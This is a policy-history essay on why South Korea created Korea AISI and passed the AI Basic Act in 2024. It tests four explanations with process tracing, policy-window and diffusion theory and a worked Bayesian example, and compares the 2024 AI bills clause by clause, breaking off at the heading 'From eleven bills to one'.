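# Why South Korea added frontier AI safety institutions to its industrial AI policy in 2024

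## What South Korea did in 2024, and four explanations for it

For years South Korea treated artificial intelligence (AI) policy as part of its industrial policy. The government paid for research, data and computing, and asked companies to follow voluntary ethical guidelines. In 2024 it added institutions for AI safety. In May it hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom, and in November it opened a state institute to study the dangers of advanced AI. On 26 December the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a framework law that places binding duties on some companies that develop or offer AI. There are at least four plausible explanations for why this happened in 2024 rather than some years earlier or later.

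Part of South Korea's new policy in 2024 concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model can write, program, translate and answer questions, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Several governments, starting with Britain and the United States, have responded by founding AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test the risks of advanced AI. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, was the sixth national one, according to Maeil Business Newspaper.

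Two existing Korean organisations do the new work. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), or MSIT, promotes the AI industry and also regulates it by administering the Act. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, sets out the ministry's powers of inspection and correction. Korea AISI is housed within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that exists to develop technology.

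### Policy before 2024

The fullest statement of the earlier approach is the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its targets for 2030 were mostly economic, including up to 455 trillion won of economic effect from AI and a rise from tenth to third in the world for digital competitiveness. The government also wanted its regulatory environment to rank among the world's five best, up from 26th. President Moon Jae-in promised developers a system of "approve first, regulate later", and a 2020 budget of 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI, about 50% more than in 2019. The strategy also covered ethics, as the last of its nine parts.

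A year later, on 23 December 2020, the ministries jointly issued ethical standards for AI, with three principles (human dignity, the common good, the proper use of technology) and ten requirements such as privacy and transparency. The standards had no legal force. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, finds their content conventional by international comparison but distinctive in its open commitment to industrial growth and self-regulation, an approach it calls "promote-first, regulate-later".

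That approach continued after its first scandal. In December 2020 the start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old student, which soon made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. The privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021 under the existing data protection law. The affair also prompted bills with stricter rules. Park and colleagues consider it a turning point in public awareness, but they see no fundamental move away from self-regulation in government policy. South Korea had also chaired the expert group that drafted the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and it helped draft UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Both were voluntary, so, as Park and colleagues point out, they put little pressure on Seoul to change its domestic policy.

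In mid-2023 the emphasis was much the same. *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a briefing on pending AI bills from the law firm Shin & Kim, said the government was focused on promotion. It also described a worry that a law built around regulation could endanger the country's "AI sovereignty" while the United States and China were pulling ahead.

### From the first bill to a law in force

When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the Act's passage, it dated the law's history from July 2020, and later accounts such as the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) do the same. The July 2020 bill was the first on AI in the 21st National Assembly (2020–2024), but Park and colleagues list two AI promotion bills from autumn 2019, both of which lapsed with the previous Assembly.

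| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lawmakers introduce the first AI bill of the 21st National Assembly |
| 23 December 2020 | The government issues non-binding ethical standards for AI |
| 24 November 2021 | Lawmakers introduce a bill with specific duties for "high-risk AI" |
| 7 December 2022 | Lawmakers introduce a promotion bill with lighter high-risk duties |
| 14 February 2023 | A consolidated AI bill clears a committee stage, then stalls |
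| November 2023 | South Korea agrees at the Bletchley Park summit to co-host the next one |
| 4 April 2024 | MSIT launches a public-private AI council with the goal of a top-three place in the world |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the AI Seoul Summit |
| 22 May 2024 | The science minister announces a plan for a safety institute at ETRI |
| End of May 2024 | The 21st National Assembly ends and its pending AI bills lapse |
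| September 2024 | The National AI Committee, with the president in the chair, begins work |
| September 2024 | The new Assembly holds its first major hearing on AI legislation |
| 18 October 2024 | MSIT sets the institute's opening for November |
| 26 November 2024 | The Assembly's science committee approves a bill that merges 19 others |
| 27 November 2024 | Korea AISI opens in Pangyo, south of Seoul |
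| 3 December 2024 | President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law |
| 17 December 2024 | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approves the bill |
| 26 December 2024 | The full Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the Act |
| End of December 2025 | The Assembly amends the Act before it takes effect |
| 21 January 2026 | The government promulgates the enforcement decree, which fills in the details |
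| 22 January 2026 | The Act and the decree enter into force |

The committee vote and the opening of the institute came one day apart, and a constitutional crisis began the following week. The law professor Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act passed during that crisis, with overwhelming support from both main camps. The Assembly had already impeached President Yoon, so the law's final stage is hard to credit to his own programme, whatever part he played in the summit.

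### The three outcomes

"AI safety institutions" covers three separate things here, and they need not have the same cause.

Korea AISI is the simplest case. The president and MSIT could found it inside an existing laboratory without waiting for parliament, and it opened a month before the Act passed. Article 12 of the Act then gave it a legal basis.

The rules on high-impact AI came from the Assembly. They cover AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in areas listed in the Act, such as hospitals, nuclear plants, hiring and loan decisions. The rules depend on how AI is used, so a bank with a modest scoring model can fall under them. Lawmakers had been arguing over such duties since 2021, when they still used the term "high-risk" AI. Park and colleagues describe how industry objected to the high-risk requirements in the consolidated bill of 2023, while civil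 society groups objected to the permissive principle behind the rest of the bill. The idea for these rules therefore predates the May 2024 summit, though the summit could have helped to get them passed.

Article 32, the frontier clause, places a safety duty on high-performance AI, which the law identifies by the computing power used to train it. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A model can cross it even if no hospital or bank ever uses the model. Jie (2026), in the Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials described legal safety obligations for frontier AI as a world first when the Act took effect. If that is right, lawmakers had a foreign statute in force to copy for the high-impact rules but not for this clause, so its origin needs a separate explanation.

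### Whether 2024 was a shift

The law only partly supports the view that South Korea shifted from promotion to safety in 2024. In its announcement, MSIT listed ten articles that support the industry, in areas such as research funding, training data, data centres, industrial clusters, start-ups and skilled workers, and three that put duties on companies: Article 31 on transparency, Article 32 on safety and Article 34 on high-impact AI. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the Act's mandates, describes the Act as combining strategy, promotion and regulation in one statute.

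The government also kept promoting AI around the time of the law. MSIT announced the institute's opening date at a meeting that also dealt with tax credits for cloud computing and a new investment fund, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. In February 2025 the acting president announced more than $700 million and a "national AI team" to build a Korean large language model, according to Lee's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (2025). Lee Jae Myung's government, which took office that June, kept the goal of ranking among the world's top three in AI. The government also still prefers soft rules. The national ethics principles that MSIT published in August 2026 are again non-binding, which experts criticized in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

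DLA Piper calls the Act the first Korean statute with legal requirements specific to AI, and before November 2024 no Korean public body had the safety of advanced models as its main task. "Addition" seems a better word than "shift" for these changes, because industrial policy carried on much as before. The question is why South Korea made these three additions when it did.

### The four explanations

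According to the hosting explanation, South Korea needed a commitment of its own to show because it would be asking other governments and companies for theirs. In November 2023 it had agreed to co-host a summit on the safety of the most advanced models. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) told his guests about a plan for a safety institute. When the institute opened, MSIT presented it as a follow-up to the summit, The Korea Times (2024) reported.

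Supporters of the champions explanation argue that light, predictable national rules suit the large Korean companies that build AI, such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom, better than no rules. The companies can plan investment around such rules and show foreign customers that their products are safe. At the September 2024 hearing, Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI laboratory, asked for a minimal set of standards, according to The Korea Times (2024). Korea AISI's first director promised to clear obstacles for Korean companies abroad, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

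According to the ambition explanation, the state itself drove the change. A country that wants to build frontier models and rank among the top three AI powers needs public trust and people who can test what its laboratories produce, so safety institutions belong in the same programme as data centres and chips. The top-three goal was official before the summit, as the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) had launched its public-private council in April to pursue it.

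According to the foreign-pressure explanation, South Korea acted because other governments demanded it or set examples that a trading nation could not easily ignore. By the end of 2024, the United States had an executive order on AI and the European Union had its AI Act. A press report from the summit, Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), already called safety institutes a global trend. Lawyers often interpret the Korean law this way; Linklaters' *Korea’s Won?* describes it as following in the EU's footsteps.

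Another possible explanation is public alarm at home. Park and colleagues, writing before the summit, trace the growing Korean interest in regulation to events that drew public attention, above all the Lee Luda chatbot, rather than to changes of leadership. A wave of sexual deepfakes then caused an outcry in August 2024. But the Assembly responded within weeks with a separate criminal law, and Lee notes that the AI Basic Act does not explicitly address sexual or political deepfakes. Public alarm probably made it easier to pass some AI law, but it does much less to explain a rule about computing power.

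The four explanations can all be true, and officials have drawn on several at once. When MSIT announced the Act, it pointed to American and European precedents, and its minister spoke of certainty for companies, large-scale investment and reaching the top three in AI. Neither mentioned the Seoul summit, which the ministry had described a month earlier as the origin of the institute. Official reasons are weak evidence of real ones, since a ministry will pick those that suit the occasion, but the difference is a reason to doubt that one trigger accounts for both the institute and the law.

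## How a sequence of events can test the explanations

If an event triggered a policy, then without that event the policy would have come at another time or not at all. If the Seoul summit triggered Korea AISI, South Korea would not have opened such an institute in 2024 had another country hosted the summit. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in that case, and one law and one institute in one country are too few for statistical analysis. They have to rely on the record of who did what, and in which order.

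Political scientists call this method process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence selected and analysed in light of a question and a set of hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic when one explanation makes it more likely than another does. The opening of Korea AISI in November 2024 is not diagnostic, because all four explanations account for it. The date when officials began planning the institute could be highly diagnostic.

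Collier argues that a researcher must describe particular moments well before claiming that one led to the next. For South Korea, this mostly means reading the bills, because a bill that only promotes the AI industry does not help establish when a safety duty was introduced.

### Four tests

Collier sorts evidence with four tests, which he adapts from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

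A **straw in the wind** is evidence whose presence or absence changes confidence in an explanation only slightly. For example, the first Korea AISI director's promise to help Korean companies abroad slightly supports the champions explanation. The head of any new institute inside a state technology laboratory might promise this, whatever the reason for its founding, and the explanation would have lost little support if he hadn't. Several independent straws that support the same explanation can still together be serious evidence.

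A **hoop test** can eliminate a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. The most obvious hoop test is whether the proposed cause came before its effect. For the institute, the hosting explanation passes, since the plan became public only after South Korea had agreed to co-host the summit. The explanation could still be false, because many other events also came before May 2024. The result also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Because the high-risk bill dates from 2021, before the hosting agreement, the test rules out the hypothesis that hosting inspired the high-impact rules, but not the hypothesis that hosting got them passed.

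A **smoking gun** is evidence that strongly supports a hypothesis if found but weakens it only modestly if not found. One example would be an internal MSIT memo from early 2024 arguing that the host needed an institute of its own to announce in May. Ministries don't publish most of their memos, so failing to find this one would count only a little against the hosting explanation. How much an absence matters depends on how good the search was. TASO, a British charity that gathers evidence on higher education, repeats a textbook example in which someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none. A search of parliamentary bills comes fairly close to that standard because the texts are public, but a search for traces of private lobbying falls far short of it.

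A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The same memo would provide one if it recorded that MSIT had rejected the proposal in mid-2023, when Korean companies and foreign governments were already asking for it, and had accepted it only because of the summit. Evidence this strong is rare in social science, and Collier notes that researchers more often reach the same result by combining weaker tests. In his running example, Sherlock Holmes clears two human suspects and is left with the horse, although the direct evidence against it is fairly weak. This method works only if the list of suspects is complete.

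Collier treats these labels as a heuristic, because the same piece of evidence can be a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what the researcher already believes. For example, MSIT presented Korea AISI as a follow-up to the summit. That is close to a smoking gun for a researcher who thinks ministries usually give their real reasons, but only a straw in the wind for one who thinks a ministry that had just hosted a summit would link almost anything to it.

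### Policy windows

Two theories of policy-making can supply predictions to test. One, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984, is about timing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three "streams" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream consists of the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream consists of the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed. The political stream consists of circumstances such as a change of government. A policy window is a short opportunity to join all three. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who invest time and energy in a proposal, try to use the window to attach their solution to a current problem.

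Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's theory to a 1972 model of organisations as containing, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". If Kingdon is right, a Korean safety clause may be considerably older than the event that got it passed, so the origin of the idea and the timing of its adoption need separate evidence.

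Windows differ in how predictable they are. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, derives four types from Kingdon's work, and South Korea offers a candidate for each:

- A routine political window follows a fixed procedure, such as the change from one National Assembly to the next in May 2024.
- A discretionary political window comes from the behaviour of individual politicians, such as the decision to co-host a summit.
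- A spillover window opens when a related issue gets drawn into a debate already under way. A duty on frontier models, added to a bill about high-risk uses of AI, would be a case.
- A random window comes from a crisis or accident, such as the Lee Luda scandal.

Howlett also tested whether issues reach the agenda by chance. He counted mentions of six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992. If policy windows opened at random, the mentions should have followed an irregular pattern, but all six issues showed fairly strong cycles.

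Predictable windows make causes harder to date because officials can prepare before the window opens. Korean officials knew six months ahead that a summit was coming, so a test of the hosting explanation should look for effects from November 2023, not May 2024. For the Act, the routine window is a rival to all four explanations. The old Assembly's term ended before it passed a law, and the new one needed some months to hold hearings and merge bills, so the Act's passage at the end of 2024 may partly reflect that calendar. But the calendar cannot explain why the Act contains a frontier clause.

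The theory is too easy to apply after the event, because whenever a law passes, someone can find a window that was open at the time. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that many applications lack rigour and do not define or measure the key concepts consistently. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, an article on the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, adds that windows vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest. A fair test therefore has to include failed windows, such as the Lee Luda scandal, which led to bills but not to an AI law.

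### Policy diffusion

The other theory, diffusion, is about influence between countries. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), which opens a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, defines diffusion as occurring when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Its null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence for diffusion must overturn, is that each government decides independently. The champions and ambition explanations, in their pure forms, are versions of that null hypothesis for South Korea.

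Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms, and each would leave different traces.

Coercion means that a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives through threats, rewards or control of information. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful actor, establish that it wanted this policy, and show how it exerted influence. Evidence that a trading partner pressed South Korea for lighter AI rules would count against coercion as a cause of the new duties. In a softer form of coercion, a large power sets a standard for its own reasons and smaller countries have little choice but to follow.

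Under the competition explanation, governments match the policies of their rivals for investment and exports. South Korea's direct rivals are its economic equals, so the test is whether it acted after they did. Simmons and colleagues mostly have deregulation in mind, and competition doesn't easily explain new legal duties. A supporter would have to argue that customers prefer products from a regulated market, or that Seoul kept its rules lighter than those of its rivals.

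Learning means that results abroad change officials' beliefs about what works, so adoption should follow evidence of success. In 2024 foreign AI laws and safety institutes were too new to have much of a record, so learning in this strict sense seems unlikely to have played a large part. Officials could still have picked up technical methods, or ideas about how to set up an institute, from foreign colleagues.

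Emulation means that a government adopts a policy because respected countries have it or experts recommend it, before anyone can tell whether it works. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a review article, describes a school of thought that traces policy norms to expert communities and international organisations. Governments that emulate may adopt a policy formally well before they put it into practice. Simmons and colleagues cite research on international labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose as a result only in the developed ones. The equivalent would be an AI safety institute that has a familiar name and a launch ceremony but does little testing of models afterwards.

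In the conclusion to a later book on the subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation, and doubt that governments learn in the fully rational way economics textbooks describe. Their cases are mainly economic policies such as taxation and privatisation, so the findings are only a mild reason to expect competition and emulation to be more common than fully rational learning in AI safety policy.

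Simmons and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the mechanisms are blurred, and hosting a summit blurs them further. Other governments watch the host, and it is surrounded by experts who share a view of good policy. Some of what looks like an effect of hosting could therefore be emulation that would have happened in South Korea anyway. The best way to separate the two is to look at countries that had similar foreign contacts but did not host.

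### What each explanation predicts

The table applies these ideas to the four explanations. The predictions are deliberately specific, because a vague one would fit whatever happened.

| Evidence | Hosting | Champions | Ambition | Foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Plans start after November 2023 and bunch around May 2024 | Clauses advance once large companies ask for them or drop their objections | Safety steps follow decisions on national models and computing | Steps follow foreign laws or requests, whoever hosts the summit |
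| Wording | Terms and commitments from the summit texts | Narrow duties, high thresholds, generous exemptions | Safety duties tied to support for Korean model developers | Definitions and numbers from foreign rules |
| Official reasons | A host's responsibility; follow-up to the summit | Certainty for business; access to export markets | A top-three place; public trust in Korean models | International standards; compatibility with partners |
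| Company behaviour | Companies sign pledges for the summit but lobby little beforehand | Companies lobby for the rules before the text is settled | Companies accept testing along with state chips, data and money | Exporters ask for rules that match those of their foreign markets |
| After the trigger is gone | Budgets and attention shrink once the summit is over | Lawmakers soften the rules when they begin to cost large companies money | Institutions last as long as the state pays for frontier models | Seoul relaxes its rules when foreign governments relax theirs |

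Some rows of the table are stronger evidence than others. Official reasons are weak evidence because a government can easily state them whether or not they drove its decision. Shared wording is stronger evidence, particularly a shared number, because two governments seldom choose the same unusual figure by accident. But a number is evidence only about the time when it was chosen. The 10^26 threshold comes from the enforcement decree of January 2026, so a foreign source for that figure would reveal more about how the decree was drafted than about why the Assembly wanted a frontier clause in 2024.

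The last row has a different advantage. Politicians can stage an announcement to suit a summit, but keeping up a budget for years to make that announcement look sincere is more expensive. The row's weakness is that institutions tend to outlast the reasons for creating them, since an agency acquires staff, a legal basis and a director with an interest in its survival. If Korea AISI faded after the summit, that would therefore support the hosting explanation quite strongly, while its survival would count against that explanation only slightly.

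### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes this kind of weighing explicit. The researcher gives each explanation a starting probability, then estimates how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. To get the updated probabilities, the researcher multiplies the two numbers for each explanation and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

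The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Assume that the founding of Korea AISI had exactly one main trigger, and that each of the four candidates starts at 25%. The evidence is that MSIT, at the institute's opening, presented it as a follow-up to the summit. If hosting the summit was the trigger, the ministry would very probably present the institute that way, so the likelihood of the evidence is 0.8. The likelihood is 0.2 if the trigger was the companies' interests, because the ministry would more likely have talked about exports, and 0.3 if it was national ambition, because it would more likely have talked about the top three. It is 0.5 if the trigger was foreign pressure, because the government might well have preferred to mention a summit it had hosted itself. The four likelihoods need not add up to one, since each assumes a different trigger.

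For the hosting explanation the calculation is:

(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.20 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 44%

The same steps give about 11% for champions, 17% for ambition and 28% for foreign pressure. Hosting is now the most likely main trigger, but its probability is still below 50%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show (in per cent, rounded):

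| Assumption | Hosting | Champions | Ambition | Foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original likelihoods: 0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 44 | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Hosting likelihood falls to 0.5 | 33 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| MSIT would probably mention the summit anyway: 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 30 | 22 | 22 | 26 |
| Original likelihoods, but hosting starts at 10% and the others at 30% | 21 | 16 | 24 | 39 |
| Original evidence counted twice | 63 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

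In the third row, the evidence is as likely under the hosting explanation as before, but it supports that explanation much less because it has become likely under the other explanations too. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all four would not change the result.

The last row shows the common mistake of treating related statements as independent evidence. If the ministry's statement simply repeated the account President Yoon gave at the summit six months earlier, the two are closer to one piece of evidence. Counting both at full strength would then raise the probability of the hosting explanation from 44% to 63% without justification.

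Bayes' rule also shows why finding a smoking gun changes an explanation's probability much more than failing to find one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of finding the imagined MSIT memo if hosting was the trigger and a 1% chance under each of the other explanations. Finding it would raise the probability that hosting was the trigger from 25% to about 87%, while not finding it would lower that probability only to about 21%.

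Scholars disagree about whether historians and political scientists should put numbers on their judgements. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, concludes that explicit Bayesian process tracing holds promise "but not yet proof" of improving causal inference. For South Korea, the numbers would be little more than guesses. The exercise is still useful because it makes researchers ask how likely the evidence would be if their preferred explanation were false.

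### Where the method can mislead

The calculation assumed a single main trigger, which may be wrong. The state's ambition could have led it to provide the laboratory and the money, large companies could have consented, and the summit could have set a deadline. In that case, evidence that hosting the summit mattered would no longer count against ambition. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Zaks with describing three kinds of rival explanation that are not mutually exclusive, and he considers the tests far more valuable when researchers take these into account. It also helps to examine the month in which Korea AISI opened, its tasks, and the frontier clause in the Act separately, because they may have different causes.

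The reasons officials give may not be their real ones. A stated reason deserves more weight when it was awkward or politically damaging to give, such as when a minister defends a safety duty to an industry audience that dislikes it. MSIT's reference to the summit at the opening of Korea AISI was neither awkward nor damaging, so it deserves less weight.

A constant condition cannot by itself explain why something happened when it did. South Korea has depended on exports for decades, and its ambition to rank near the top in digital technology was official by 2019. Both may well have been necessary for what happened in 2024, but both were also present from 2020 to 2022, when the government was content with voluntary guidelines. Supporters of the ambition explanation therefore have to identify something that changed shortly before 2024, such as a new programme to build frontier models. So do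 those who cite the country's general exposure to foreign markets.

Finally, researchers can easily adjust an explanation until it fits the evidence. A supporter of the hosting explanation could say that MSIT left the summit out of its announcement of the Act because the summit had influenced the Act indirectly, by changing what lawmakers regarded as normal. That could be true, but nothing in the announcement supports it. TASO advises that the more a researcher modifies a hypothesis after contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and test them. If the summit did change lawmakers' minds, bills from after May 2024 should contain safety provisions that earlier ones lacked, and lawmakers should have cited the summit when arguing for those provisions.

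## When each safety clause appeared in parliament

Duties on high-risk AI date back to bills from November 2021, but the first documented clauses on a safety institute and on computing power are in bills of the 22nd National Assembly. That Assembly convened on 30 May 2024, eight days after the Seoul summit ended, so its bills would have come after the summit even if another country had hosted it.

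### The bills of 2020 to 2024

Most early bills of the previous Assembly treated AI as an industry to build up. Park and colleagues list one on AI industrial complexes from 19 October 2020 and another on AI technology from ten days later. That same year, the lawmaker Yang Hyang-ja proposed a law to foster the industry. She worried that Korean companies were slow to adopt AI. In a 2018 survey of 200 of them, 16% were preparing to adopt AI and 12.5% were using it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Assemblywoman Yang Hyang-ja Proposes the "Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry"*.

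Two bills filed in 2021 had similar titles but treated safety differently. The Act on Artificial Intelligence, filed on 19 July, devoted nearly three quarters of its text to developing and using AI. Developers had to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, but faced no penalty if they did not. The Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, filed on 24 November, created a category of high-risk AI, defined by its effect on lives, safety and fundamental rights. It gave specific duties to developers and operators of such systems, and rights to users. Park and colleagues interpret the contrast as a disagreement about governance that followed the Lee Luda affair. The December 2022 bill kept the high-risk category but reduced operators' duties to notifying users, and left it to the government to make AI more trustworthy.

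The stricter Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability followed on 28 February 2023, two weeks after a subcommittee had approved the consolidated bill, which never got past the full science committee. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) contains a translation. The liability bill named seven types of high-risk AI, including biometric recognition, hiring, credit evaluation and immigration control. It would have required developers to assess risks to life, keep records that let others trace a system's results, ensure human supervision and strengthen cybersecurity. Users could have asked for explanations and raised objections, and a new committee would have mediated disputes.

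The consolidated bill ran into trouble over a different clause, "permit first, regulate later", which would have written into law the government's existing approach of letting companies release AI products by default and intervening afterwards. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer quoted by Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, recalls that lawmakers concentrated on this approach at first, and that concerns about generative AI and deepfakes then kept the bill from passing. Four civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, claim some of the credit for the clause's removal. In *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a submission to the Assembly, they note that the 21st Assembly deleted it after civil society objected. The groups are not neutral about their own influence,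 but they had little reason to invent a deletion that the lawmakers reading the submission could check.

The deletion matters to the search for the first frontier clause because it shows that the consolidated bill was still changing after February 2023. None of the documented bills from before the summit provides for a safety institute or sets a computing threshold. The liability bill is the clearest case. Its sponsors had large models in mind, since their stated reasons describe how ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. But the bill regulated AI by field of use, and its own summary, which covers the bill through its last article, mentions neither an institute nor computing power.

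The question cannot be settled for the consolidated bill. A working draft from early 2024 could have contained either clause, and drafts that never become formal bills leave little public record. Such a draft would count against the hosting explanation only if it dated from before November 2023, when South Korea agreed to co-host the summit. A draft from spring 2024 would fit the explanation fairly well.

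### The eleven bills of 2024

Nine AI bills lapsed when the old Assembly's term ended, and lawmakers had introduced 11 new ones by 28 October 2024, according to Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024). The law firm thought their basic structure had not changed much. Three of the new bills, from Ahn Cheol-soo, Jo In-cheol and Kim Seong-won, had the same title as the December 2022 bill.

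Hwang Hee's bill is more useful as evidence because it nearly repeats a text from before the summit, the liability bill of February 2023. The two bills have the same title, the same seven types of high-risk AI and the same six duties for developers. Neither provides for a safety institute or a duty tied to computing power, so in this one case the summit had no visible effect on the proposal.

The civil-society submission of 31 October compares all 11 bills clause by clause. The table shows the parts related to safety, with the bills in order of filing.

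| Sponsor (bill number) | Side | High-risk category | Labels on generative AI | Safety institute | Duty on large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo (2200053) | Ruling party | High-risk area | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jeong Jeom-sik (2200543) | Ruling party | High-risk area | Yes | Yes | Generative AI above a computing threshold |
| Jo In-cheol (2200673) | Opposition | High-risk area | No | No | No |
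| Kim Seong-won (2200675) | Ruling party | High-risk area | No | No | No |
| Min Hyung-bae (2201158) | Opposition | High-risk area | Yes | No | No |
| Kwon Chil-seung (2201399) | Opposition | High-risk AI, types left to a decree | No | No | No |
| Han Min-soo (2203072) | Opposition | High-risk area | Yes | No | No |
| Hwang Hee (2203235) | Opposition | High-risk AI, own list | No | No | No |
| Bae Joon-young (2203297) | Ruling party | High-risk area | Yes | No | No |
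| Lee Hoon-ki (2203960) | Opposition | High-risk area | Yes | No | No |
| Kim Woo-young (2204250) | Opposition | High-risk area | No | No | High-risk general-purpose models |

The order in which the bills were filed is easier to establish than the exact dates. The first two digits of a bill number identify the Assembly and the rest number the bills in order of arrival, so Ahn's was the 53rd bill of the new term. Daum's *[Bills in Focus] Support for small air services, safe environment for AI* (2024), a press list of new proposals, included it on 17 June. Jeong's had been filed by 1 July, when the civil-society groups published a first opinion about it. The remaining nine followed by the end of October.

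The first documented computing threshold therefore appeared between 30 May and 1 July 2024, and the first documented institute clause between 30 May and 17 June. The government had already officially announced at the Seoul summit that it planned to set up an institute, according to SPRi's *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), a briefing on safety institutes abroad. So unless an earlier draft turns up, parliament did not originate the institute.

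No such announcement explains the computing threshold. According to Lee & Ko, Jeong proposed that if the total computation used to train a generative AI model exceeded a limit to be set later by decree, its provider would have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Kim Woo-young's bill had a similar aim but used a different method. It defined general-purpose foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, and required operators of the high-risk ones to report on their training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity measures.

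Jeong and Ahn belonged to President Yoon's party, so a link between their bills and the government's summit plans is plausible, but party membership doesn't show that officials supplied the wording. Kim Woo-young, an opposition member, was one of two sponsors who wanted duties for the largest models. His bill and Kim Seong-won's were also the two with the most permissive general rule, the "permit first, regulate later" principle that the last Assembly had dropped. Lawmakers could evidently support both industry and frontier safety.

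Nine of the 11 bills had no institute and nine had no duty on large models, which also counts against a broad summit effect. Supporters of the hosting explanation can argue that a bill did not need an institute clause once MSIT was setting up an institute anyway. That doesn't explain the missing duties on large models, because no ministry could impose such duties on companies without a statute.

### What the bills had in common

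The nine "high-risk area" lists were largely the same. They covered energy and drinking water, healthcare and medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, and decisions on hiring and loans. Most also included transport and decisions by public bodies. Eight of the bills also placed similar duties on operators. Jeong's version required a risk management plan, documentation, explanations of results as far as technically possible, user protection, human oversight and anything else the national AI committee decided.

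The nine bills are worded so similarly that their sponsors probably worked from a shared template, most likely one inherited from the 21st Assembly. The bills are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. Their lists do show that, by the time the new term began, regulation of high-risk uses had become a standard part of Korean AI bills from both sides of the chamber.

Industrial aims were just as common. Jo In-cheol presented his bill as a way to make Gwangju a centre of AI, and it offered support for research, industrial clusters and demonstration projects, according to Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*. The same bill required an emergency stop for AI products. The civil-society groups liked this requirement but wanted to limit it to high-risk systems.

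The four groups considered most of the bills too weak. No bill penalised a company for breaching its high-risk duties, although three let the science minister recommend compliance. The ministry had argued that penalties needed a social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions did not need one too. Only Kwon's bill prohibited any kind of AI outright, and it left a decree to specify which kinds. Hwang's was the only bill that gave users of high-risk AI a right to an explanation and a right to object. The groups also wanted an independent regulator, whereas every bill assumed that MSIT would be in charge. They accused the ministry of favouring industrial promotion and showing little interest in safety and human rights.

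They did support a safety institute. They also asked lawmakers to extend Jeong's duty from generative AI to general-purpose AI above a certain level, arguing that companies would use such models for predictions and decisions as well as for producing text and images. They cited the EU's AI Act and the American executive order, which both require testing of the riskiest models. The submission does not mention the Seoul summit.

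### From eleven bills to one

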